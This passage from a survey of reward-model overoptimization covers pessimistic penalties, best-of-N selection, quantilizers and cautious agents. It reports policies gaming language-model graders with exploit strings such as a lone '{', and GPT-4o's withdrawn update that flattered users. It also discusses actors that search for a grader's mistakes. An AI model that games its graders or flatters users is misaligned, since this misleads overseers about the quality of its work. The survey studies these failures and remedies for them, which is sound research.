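Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best. The extra data for later proxies does not explain the whole improvement, because proxies trained on only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. Averaging the proxies from all rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger proxies, though, taking either the average or the minimum came close to training on the labels from all rounds.

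Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even with new proxies. Gao and colleagues' formula also assumes that each round continues from the last, but it divides the distance into short steps. Wolf and colleagues' rounds were long enough for a model to overoptimize within a single round, so their result suggests that long rounds are risky but is a weak test of the formula.

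### When the more accurate judge trains the worse model

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal test losses are equally robust to optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that accuracy can be misleading for judges that write their verdicts as text. They trained two types of judge, one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict and one that writes only the verdict. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a gold model with 32 billion parameters supplied the labels.

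At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models with DPO on newly generated pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak in gold ratings. Similarly, training with an early version of one reasoning judge, which had 79.2% accuracy, produced a better writer than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

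These results show that a judge's accuracy on existing answers is not enough to predict how it will perform on the answers that optimization produces. They don't show that reasoning is harmful, because the two types of judge were also trained differently. Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer to begin with.

### What a gold model can and cannot replace

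A gold model is a good substitute for a fixed standard that the proxy can only approximate. It can score any number of answers, including very strange ones, so researchers can keep measuring the gold score well past its peak. The gold score has risen and then fallen with several families of models, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one gold model.

The stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues point out that annotators may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and their experiment leaves out this source of error. Reversing a quarter of the labels does not reproduce it, because random reversals average out as the data grow, while a bias that most annotators share does not.

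The gold model can also be wrong about the unusual answers that optimization finds. For the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the answer about a sponge.

A gold model that resembles the proxies may miss errors it shares with them. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and a general language model not trained on that data. Evaluation with the general model showed more overoptimization. The fall measured in a gold-model experiment may therefore be an underestimate.

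Raychev and colleagues had a similar problem. Their gold model came from the same family as the judges and gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured writers trained by verdict-only judges. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79% of held-out votes, but those stories were written by people. In one test, 94% of the stories from a highly rated writer began with the same line. A larger judge compared stories from the two types of training and picked those from writers trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

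## Language models scored by correct answers or by people

One weakness of gold-model experiments is that they rely on another learned judge. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this because a program can check the result, although a faulty argument can still end in the right number. Researchers have used such problems to test forms of pessimism that need only one reward model. These methods lower an answer's score the more unusual it is, so they don't need to measure disagreement within an ensemble. For summaries and chat, the experiments still rely on a language model as the final judge.

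### The KL penalty as crude pessimism

The KL penalty subtracts $\beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ from the reward model's score $\hat r(y)$ for an answer $y$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. If an answer is 100 times more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$, the penalty is $4.6\beta$.

This deduction works as a rough penalty for uncertainty if the reward model learned from the starting model's answers, because the reward model has the least evidence about answers the starting model seldom gives. But the deduction is the same whether the score is reliable or not. It also grows slowly, so an answer that has become 10,000 times more likely loses only $9.2\beta$.

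Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*. The probability of a heavy-tailed error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

Their proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting model. It picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, which lifts the average score by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is roughly

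$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\hat r > t)},$$

where $P$ is the probability under the starting model. With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. The table compares a heavy tail, $P = 1/t^3$, with a light one, $P = e^{-t}$, for $c = 10$:

| Threshold $t$ | New share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
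| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the average score rises by at least 10 with almost no penalty. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality stays the same. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using random text and, for the larger model, answers from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous case involved random text. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. A model that produced the best text they found in 1% of its answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might find worse cases.

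If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

Even a slight dependence between error and quality can make selection by score fail, as a variation on one of their examples shows. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, and all other answers get their exact score. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the highest scores belong to answers in the middle range, so selecting for ever higher scores leads to answers whose quality is at most 1.

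### A penalty that grows with the possible error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replaced the logarithm with the ratio itself. Their penalty is $\beta C$, where

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

is the average factor by which the policy has raised the probability of the answers it gives. $C$ is 1 for the starting model. Apart from a constant, it is twice the *chi-squared divergence*, another standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

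The advantage of $C$ is that it limits how wrong the reward model can be about the new policy's answers. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. Averaging over the new policy is the same as averaging over the starting model with weights $\pi/\pi_0$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r^{\star}\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C},$$

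where $r^{\star}$ is the true quality. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average error is at most 0.1 for the starting model and at most 1 for a policy with $C = 100$. KL divergence gives no such limit. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a $C$ of about 100,000.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. After the penalty, the new policy's score exceeds its true value by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C$, which is never more than $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, whatever $C$ is. For any comparison policy with coverage $C^{\star}$, this gives

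$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\star}} + \beta C^{\star} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ increases the last term by allowing exploitation, and a large $\beta$ increases the middle term by holding the policy back. The best $\beta$ makes the total $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\star}}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C^{\star} = 4$, the learned policy is at most 0.2 worse than the comparison policy. As with pessimistic value iteration, the bound depends on how well the data cover one good policy, not all policies.

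An example adapted from the paper shows the difference between the penalties. The starting model gives four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The data contain neither of the rare answers, and the reward model happens to score the bad one above the good one. With a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the bad rare answer 60% of the time and earns an average of 0.20. The best possible $\beta$ raises this average only to 0.42. With a chi-squared penalty, the best average is 0.49, almost as good as always giving the familiar answer.

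If the reward model had been right, however, a policy that maximized its score would have earned 1. The reward model is equally likely to be right or wrong here, so that policy also averages 0.5. Pessimism protects against the case where the reward model is wrong, but it doesn't improve the average.

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to DPO by changing one line. They replaced DPO's $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The method's guarantee assumes that the starting model wrote the answers in the data, that preferences follow a standard statistical model, and that the language model can represent the best penalized policy. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on the unknown coverage of the comparison policy.

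They tested the method by training a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline. These are the win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Weight $\beta$ | Passes through the data | With chi-squared | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
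| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is not significant at the usual settings (top row). The new method's performance drops much less when a developer trains for too long or sets the penalty too low. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since the new formula adds the chi-squared term to the KL term at the same $\beta$.

### When other models wrote the data

Developers often violate the assumption about who wrote the answers. UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains answers from many language models, including GPT-4, so nobody training a smaller model on it can compute how likely each answer was under the model that wrote it.

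The pessimistic DPO ensemble of Barla and colleagues does not need this information. Each member learns from a separate part of the data and uses a slightly shifted DPO objective, under which the same preferences imply a smaller difference in quality.

They compared it with the chi-squared method on UltraFeedback. The measure was the win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge:

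| Starting model | Ensemble method | Chi-squared | DPO plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The figures come from each method's best point in training, so they understate the ensemble's advantage later in training. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while the ensemble's levelled off.

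The theory is only a loose guide to these experiments. The amount of data it requires grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers. For 100 prompts with ten possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 43 ensemble members. In practice, two or three were enough. With the two 7-billion-parameter models, adding more made the results worse because each member had less data.

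The exact method draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others' agreement. This is slow when the members disagree, so the main experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token. Both methods produce a set of models rather than a single one, so developers cannot easily train the result further.

### Best-of-N without always taking the best

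Best-of-N sampling has no explicit penalty to adjust. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why true quality can fall without one as $N$ grows. Best-of-N is at most $N$ times as likely to return a particular answer as a single draft is. The coverage number $C$ is therefore at most $N$, and the reward model's average error on the chosen answers can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$.

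More drafts also make it more likely that a good answer is among them, so their bound on the loss has one term that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and another that grows with $\sqrt N$. They proved that this growth does occur for some problems. Even with the best $N$, the worst-case loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method's loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

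Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are correct and score 0.8, while most wrong drafts score 0.2. One draft in 1,000 is wrong but scores 1. Best-of-N returns a correct answer this often:

| Number of drafts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 96% | 90% | 37% | 0% |

The pessimistic selection rule uses the same drafts differently:

1. Draw $N$ drafts and score them.
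2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0,\ (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta)$ over the drafts is 1.
3. Go through the drafts in the order the model produced them. Accept each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds $\lambda$, and return the first one accepted.

In the example, $\beta = 0.1$ gives a threshold of about 0.47. The rule never accepts a draft that scores 0.2. It accepts a correct draft 62% of the time and a wrong draft with a perfect score 100% of the time, but correct drafts are 300 times more common, so the answer is correct 99.5% of the time. Drawing more drafts does not change this. The rule approximates sampling from the policy that maximizes reward minus a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable $\beta$, the rule's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that drawing more drafts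 cannot push the loss above its bound.

They tested it on sets of problems with known answers, including GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. These are the changes in accuracy relative to the original model, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 drafts per problem:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
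| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the harm done by the weakest reward model, but using a better reward model helped far more, and pessimism had no advantage with the two best ones. Many differences on the other problem sets were also too small to be significant, although Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case. They suspect that right-or-wrong scoring suits best-of-N, because their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal under such scoring if $N$ is well chosen. Grading whole proofs might show clearer differences between the methods.

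### Subtracting the surprise

The chi-squared rule lowers the chance of returning a rare answer, regardless of its content. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead gives each answer its own penalty by subtracting a prediction network's error from the reward. This reverses the technique's usual purpose. Programs that explore an unfamiliar environment sometimes earn a bonus for situations that produce large prediction errors, which are a sign of novelty.

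A small network learns to predict the internal representation of an answer at one of the reward model's layers. It trains without labels, on typical answers that the language model writes to ordinary prompts. At selection time, the squared difference between the predicted and true representations is the uncertainty $\alpha$ in the pessimistic score $\hat r - \lambda\alpha$.

In the experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered problems from GSM8K, from the harder MATH-500, and from BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The predictor trained only on GSM8K answers, and the reward model was again OASST. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of drafts, followed by the accuracy with 512:

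| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution beat the reward model even with the number of drafts at which the reward model did best, which the chi-squared rule seldom did. On the two unfamiliar sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. These results are good evidence that familiarity helps in choosing answers, but weaker evidence for lower confidence bounds, because a valid bound starts from a useful estimate.

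Some of the improvement may come from the predictor recognizing the expected answer format. Out of 1,000 answers to one problem, the reward model gave the top rank to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format for the final number. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first.

The prediction error is also not a calibrated measure of how wrong the score might be. Larger predictors reproduced the representations more accurately but led to worse selections, apparently because they could also predict unusual answers well. The method was much less effective when a random network's representation replaced the reward model's, with a final accuracy of at most 74.9% on GSM8K. If typical answers share a mistake, the prediction error for answers with that mistake will be low, so the method will barely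 penalize them.

### Language models as graders

Many developers now use a language model to compare an answer with a reference solution and take its verdict as the reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how policies learn to exploit such graders, some of which accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using GRPO, with the grader's verdict as the only reward. A hidden program checked whether the answers were correct.

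They predicted the first exploit from its *exposure*, the rate at which the starting model produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the grader wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time receives about 3.1 false rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time receives about 2.3. The more common pattern should therefore become the first exploit, even though the grader wrongly accepts the other at a higher rate.

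Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure won in all 12, while the pattern that the grader accepted most often won in only six. The grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was again a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a grader with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but they exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

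Models learned exploits only on hard problems. A false reward has a larger effect on training when the other answers in its GRPO group get no reward. The only accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.5, while each accepted answer gets 0.5 if six of the eight are accepted.

These runs are better evidence of how an exploit spreads than of how often one arises. The original model almost never produced the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them occasionally. Without this initial training, they saw no exploitation in 300 training steps.

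They used no KL penalty or other pessimism. A weak KL penalty might not have been enough, because raising a pattern from 1% of answers to nearly all of them incurs a penalty of about $4.6\beta$ per answer. That is less than a reward of 1 unless $\beta$ exceeds about 0.2.

A KL penalty did help in a similar experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A small language model was given the correct answers to GSM8K problems and graded the policy's answers from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the grades rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy learned to write unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of these effects.

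*Gradient regularization* discourages training from settling where small changes to the model have large effects on the objective. It led to better final accuracy than the KL penalty, and with it a weaker grader matched a stronger grader used without it. This method is another case of regularization serving the same purpose as pessimism, though it does not lower the scores of uncertain answers. It could backfire if the grader's errors created a broad, flat peak in the objective.

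### Approval from users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had given good results, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

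The remedies that OpenAI listed concerned testing and approval before release, and did not include a penalty for uncertain rewards. Such a penalty might have done little, because if many users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings can predict their approval with little uncertainty, and the penalty would be small.

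## Arguments about optimizers that search for a judge's mistakes

A penalty for uncertainty does little about errors that are easy to predict, such as users' approval of flattery. It can also fail if an optimizer searches well enough to find the rare cases that every judge gets wrong. The gold-model experiments do not show how serious this problem is. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

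*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes a program that is tasked with winning money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. The example can be extended to compare the proposed remedies. Suppose three separately trained judges all predict that a trading plan will earn \$10 million, more than any other plan. The plan does earn that much, but it also causes a crash that costs \$1 billion, which none of the judges predicts. Because their scores agree, the plan ranks first whether the program averages the scores, takes the minimum or penalizes disagreement.

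### Chance errors and deliberate search

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it. One of them, *regressional Goodhart*, is the same as the optimizer's curse: the score is the true quality plus random noise, so selecting high scores also selects noise that raises the score.

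Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact score, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Both can be right, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects the expected value of the chosen option but does not remove the noise. Heavy-tailed noise is more dangerous, and can also defeat a KL penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of true quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

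In *adversarial Goodhart*, another agent with its own goals makes the score fail. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The category also covers a designer who gives an agent the score as its goal, after which the agent's own optimization makes the score's errors matter more. This second case doesn't require any intention to deceive, so it is a fairly good description of an actor, which only follows its critic's slope.

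The amount of searching matters even when the judges' errors are independent. If three judges have independent, normally distributed errors, all three will overrate a plan by at least two standard deviations about once in 85,000 plans. The chance of finding such a plan among 100 random ones is about 0.1%. Among a million there are about 12, and for each of them even the lowest of the three scores is at least two standard deviations too high. An optimizer that uses information about how the judges work may not need to try a million plans, because it can construct a misleading one.

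A valid lower confidence bound would still hold under this search because it covers every option at once, including whichever one the optimizer picks. Agreement among a few judges does not provide such a bound.

### Turner's case against the actor-grader design

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against designs in which an actor proposes plans and a *grader* rates them. Suppose developers want a machine that produces diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would yield, and they succeed in making the actor want to find the plans with the highest ratings. The actor then cares about diamonds only as a way to get high ratings.

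Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, both versions of the boy behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her ratings of plans that involve being near the teacher, so the boy who cares about ratings starts to follow such plans. Once he is much cleverer than his mother, he finds bizarre plans, such as drawing strange symbols on a blackboard, that get a rating of 10 million from his model of her instead of the usual 8 or 9.

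The argument starts from the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans. People cannot build a grader that is right about all of them, and an actor optimizing for high ratings searches for the plans the grader overrates most, so a more capable actor makes the problem worse.

Turner does not expect better graders to solve this. He gave developers only about a 5% chance of training a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 10% if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor. The task seems no easier for a simple goal like diamonds than for human values in general, which suggests that the difficulty comes from a design in which the actor searches for the grader's mistakes. Turner would therefore drop the design instead of hardening the grader.

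One reader proposed what amounts to a pessimistic ensemble of graders, but suspected that a superintelligent actor could exploit it. Turner objected that the actor would still be trying to trick every grader.

His alternative is an agent that cares about the outcome itself. This agent also compares plans and sometimes overrates them, but it has a reason to avoid such errors, because a plan that only looks good yields no diamonds. It can foresee that if it generated every possible plan and took the one it rated highest, it would choose one that it had overrated. It would therefore consider fewer plans and avoid those most likely to mislead it.

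Turner accepts that such an agent can still make terrible mistakes. In an example from the discussion, the boy who cares about hard work reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. The friend isn't a surgeon, and the boy dies. Turner argues that this boy was not searching for plans that would fool him.

This agent might not reject the trading plan either. If its own understanding of markets leaves out the crash, it will choose the plan whenever it thinks of it. Considering few plans protects it. If human traders come up with this plan one time in a million, an agent that considers five plans of the kind they come up with has about a five in a million chance of encountering it, whereas an exhaustive search is certain to find it. Caring about the outcome adds protection only if something makes the agent suspicious of the plan.

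### What Turner's critics disputed

One critic objected that the argument does not distinguish between two kinds of grader. The first is part of the world, like a manager who approves proposals, and the actor can influence it through real actions such as bribery. The second is a procedure inside the agent that rates imagined plans. The critic agreed that an actor could exploit an internal grader too, but saw no connection between that risk and how open-ended the task is or how dangerous the actions are. Turner replied that he meant the internal kind. He added that open-ended tasks are still harder to grade because more can happen in them. For example, a position in a computer game is much less likely to manipulate a judge emotionally than a situation in the real world.

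If the grader only rates imagined plans, its errors are fixed before the search begins, and a valid pessimistic margin could in principle cover them. But if a plan can change the grader, a margin based on the grader's past errors may no longer be large enough.

People were also confused about whether the argument concerns training. Turner's argument is about what a finished agent wants, and he does not object to developers rewarding an agent during training each time it touches a diamond. Such training makes rewarded behaviour more common but does not necessarily make the agent want high ratings. For example, the language models that learned to write too many lists may not have wanted anything from their reward models.

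Turner's argument therefore applies most directly to best-of-N sampling and other systems that search for high ratings each time they run. It applies to a trained policy only if the policy has learned to aim at the ratings. But a policy without that aim can still learn to exploit the judge's errors during training, so this problem remains even if Turner is right about what policies aim for.

The most persistent reply was to ask what the alternative is. Developers have to give an agent its values somehow, normally by evaluating its behaviour. If they mistakenly reward bad plans, the agent acquires the wrong values and will pursue them as effectively as the other agent pursues high ratings. It might, for example, come to value the sight of diamonds and tamper with its own perception.

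A defender of Turner's position answered that the grader design works only if the actor aims at the grader's ratings and the grader withstands anything the actor can think of. The other design would work if the agent acquired the right values, even if it sometimes made mistakes in pursuing them. The critic replied that giving an agent the right values already requires evaluating its plans accurately, and that anyone who could do that would also have a robust grader.

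The defender suggested getting around this by examining the agent's reasoning during training. Developers could then correct its motives even if its plans were too complex for them to judge. The critic conceded that an 80% solution to evaluation might be enough to instil values, while a grader under attack might need 99%. They agreed that it was not obvious which design was more promising. Their disagreement depends largely on how much error the training process can tolerate, and neither offered experimental evidence on that.

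Another reader worried that an AI that limits its search might lose to one that does not. Turner thought exhaustive search would be the disadvantage, because it wastes effort on defending the agent against its own misleading plans. Neither of them specified how much search is safe.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise way to limit optimization, called a *quantilizer*, in a paper presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of plans, for example plans weighted by how likely a person is to choose them. It ranks the plans by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer that picks the highest-rated plan that has any chance of occurring in the base distribution.

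The guarantee, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates with proofs, follows from one inequality. If the base distribution $D$ gives plan $a$ a probability of $D(a)$, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it satisfies

$$Q_q(a) \;\le\; \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

For any hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all plans gives

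$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

A 0.01-quantilizer, which picks from the top 1%, therefore has at most 100 times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which plans cause it.

In the trading case, the crash plan has a probability of one in a million in the base distribution, so its expected cost there is \$1,000 per decision. The table adds illustrative figures for the average profit:

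| Rule | Chance of the crash plan | Average profit | Expected crash cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | 1 in 1,000,000 | \$50,000 | \$1,000 | \$49,000 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | \$400,000 | \$100,000 | \$300,000 |
| Pick from the top 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | \$600,000 | \$1,000,000 | −\$400,000 |
| Take the top-rated plan | Certain | \$10 million | \$1 billion | −\$990 million |

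The quantilizer ranks the crash plan first and does not detect that it is a mistake. It only limits how often it acts on that ranking. The best $q$ also depends on the size of the hidden cost, which the developers can't see.

The random choice is essential. *When to use quantilization* notes that a program can also combine imitation and optimization by subtracting a penalty for unusual plans from each score, but it will then tend to settle on a single plan. Suppose the penalty is \$1 million for every factor of ten in rarity. The crash plan loses \$6 million to the penalty and still scores \$4 million, while a plan that traders choose one time in 1,000 and that earns \$1 million scores −\$2 million. The program picks the crash plan every time. A KL penalty on a language model instead applies to the whole distribution of answers, so it favours a policy that keeps some randomness.

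Taylor proved that quantilizers give the best possible guarantee when the hidden effects of a plan can only be harmful. Carey showed that this guarantee can fail if hidden effects can also be beneficial. For example, some ordinary plans might have enormous hidden harms and others enormous hidden benefits, which cancel in the base distribution. The top 1% might contain the harmful plans without the beneficial ones. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

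MIRI also notes that a quantilizer's risk grows with repeated decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the 0.01-quantilizer has a 63% chance of choosing the crash plan at least once, compared with 1% for the human traders. If the harm comes from a particular combination of three decisions, quantilizing each one separately can make that combination $100^3$, or a million, times more likely. Quantilizing the whole sequence as one plan limits the increase to a factor of 100 but requires a base distribution of complete plans.

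Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the program received a misleading reward. In a version of Hopper, for example, the reward was for leaning forward, while the true goal was to stay upright and move ahead. The ordinary optimizer learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers learned only from the human demonstrations that scored highest on the misleading reward, and they did better on the true goal than ordinary optimizers in all three tasks.

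Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. On Hopper, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than imitation, but on the other two tasks, a hill-climbing car and video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. These results support limiting optimization when a reward is misleading, but they do not show that a quantilizer reliably improves on the people it learns from.

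### An agent that expects the worst of its world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies pessimism to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. The idealized agent has a large collection of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any series of actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. To choose a policy, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of those models is highest.

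Suppose the agent has three models with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. A familiar plan is worth 0.6 in all of them. A new plan is worth 0.9 in the first two but 0 in the third. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the new plan. With $\beta = 0.98$, it has to include the third, so it chooses the familiar plan. An agent that averaged over all three models would choose the new plan, whose average value is 0.87.

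An agent this cautious might never learn anything new, so it has a *mentor*, such as a human expert, who can choose actions for it. The agent is more likely to hand over a decision when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own worst-case estimate. It always hands over the decision when that estimate is zero for every policy.

The main safety theorem covers a broad class of events that have not yet happened in the agent's history. For any such event, a large enough $\beta$ makes it very probable that the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time. The proof uses a world-model that is identical to the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, so no observation before the event can count against it. If $\beta$ is high enough to include this model, any policy that causes the event has no value in the worst case, and the agent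 chooses something else or asks the mentor.

If $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to this gloomy model, the chance that the protection fails is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

With $w_E = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the formula gives an upper bound of 50 on the risk, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999$. $\beta$ must be even higher for events that the agent initially considers less likely to start a disaster.

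Cohen and Hutter also proved that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

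The agent can run only with very simple collections of models, and the collection must include a true model of the world. The results about reward apply only in the limit and do not show how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The agent is also as reluctant to cause a beneficial event for the first time as a harmful one, so it may depend on the mentor to cause such beneficial events first. The theorem does not restrict the mentor, who could cause the crash.

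In the trading case, this agent would probably reject the plan if $\beta$ is high enough and no crash has occurred in its history. It would do so even though all three judges predict a large profit, because it also considers a world in which causing a crash ends all reward. If a crash has already occurred, the agent may have learned that reward continues afterwards. The theorem then no longer covers crashes in general, though it could still cover a crash larger than any before.

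This protection comes from the enormous collection of models, which must include one that correctly predicts which actions lead to a crash. A practical version might replace the collection with a few trained networks. If all of them failed to predict the crash, as the three judges did, their lowest prediction would still be a profit of \$10 million.
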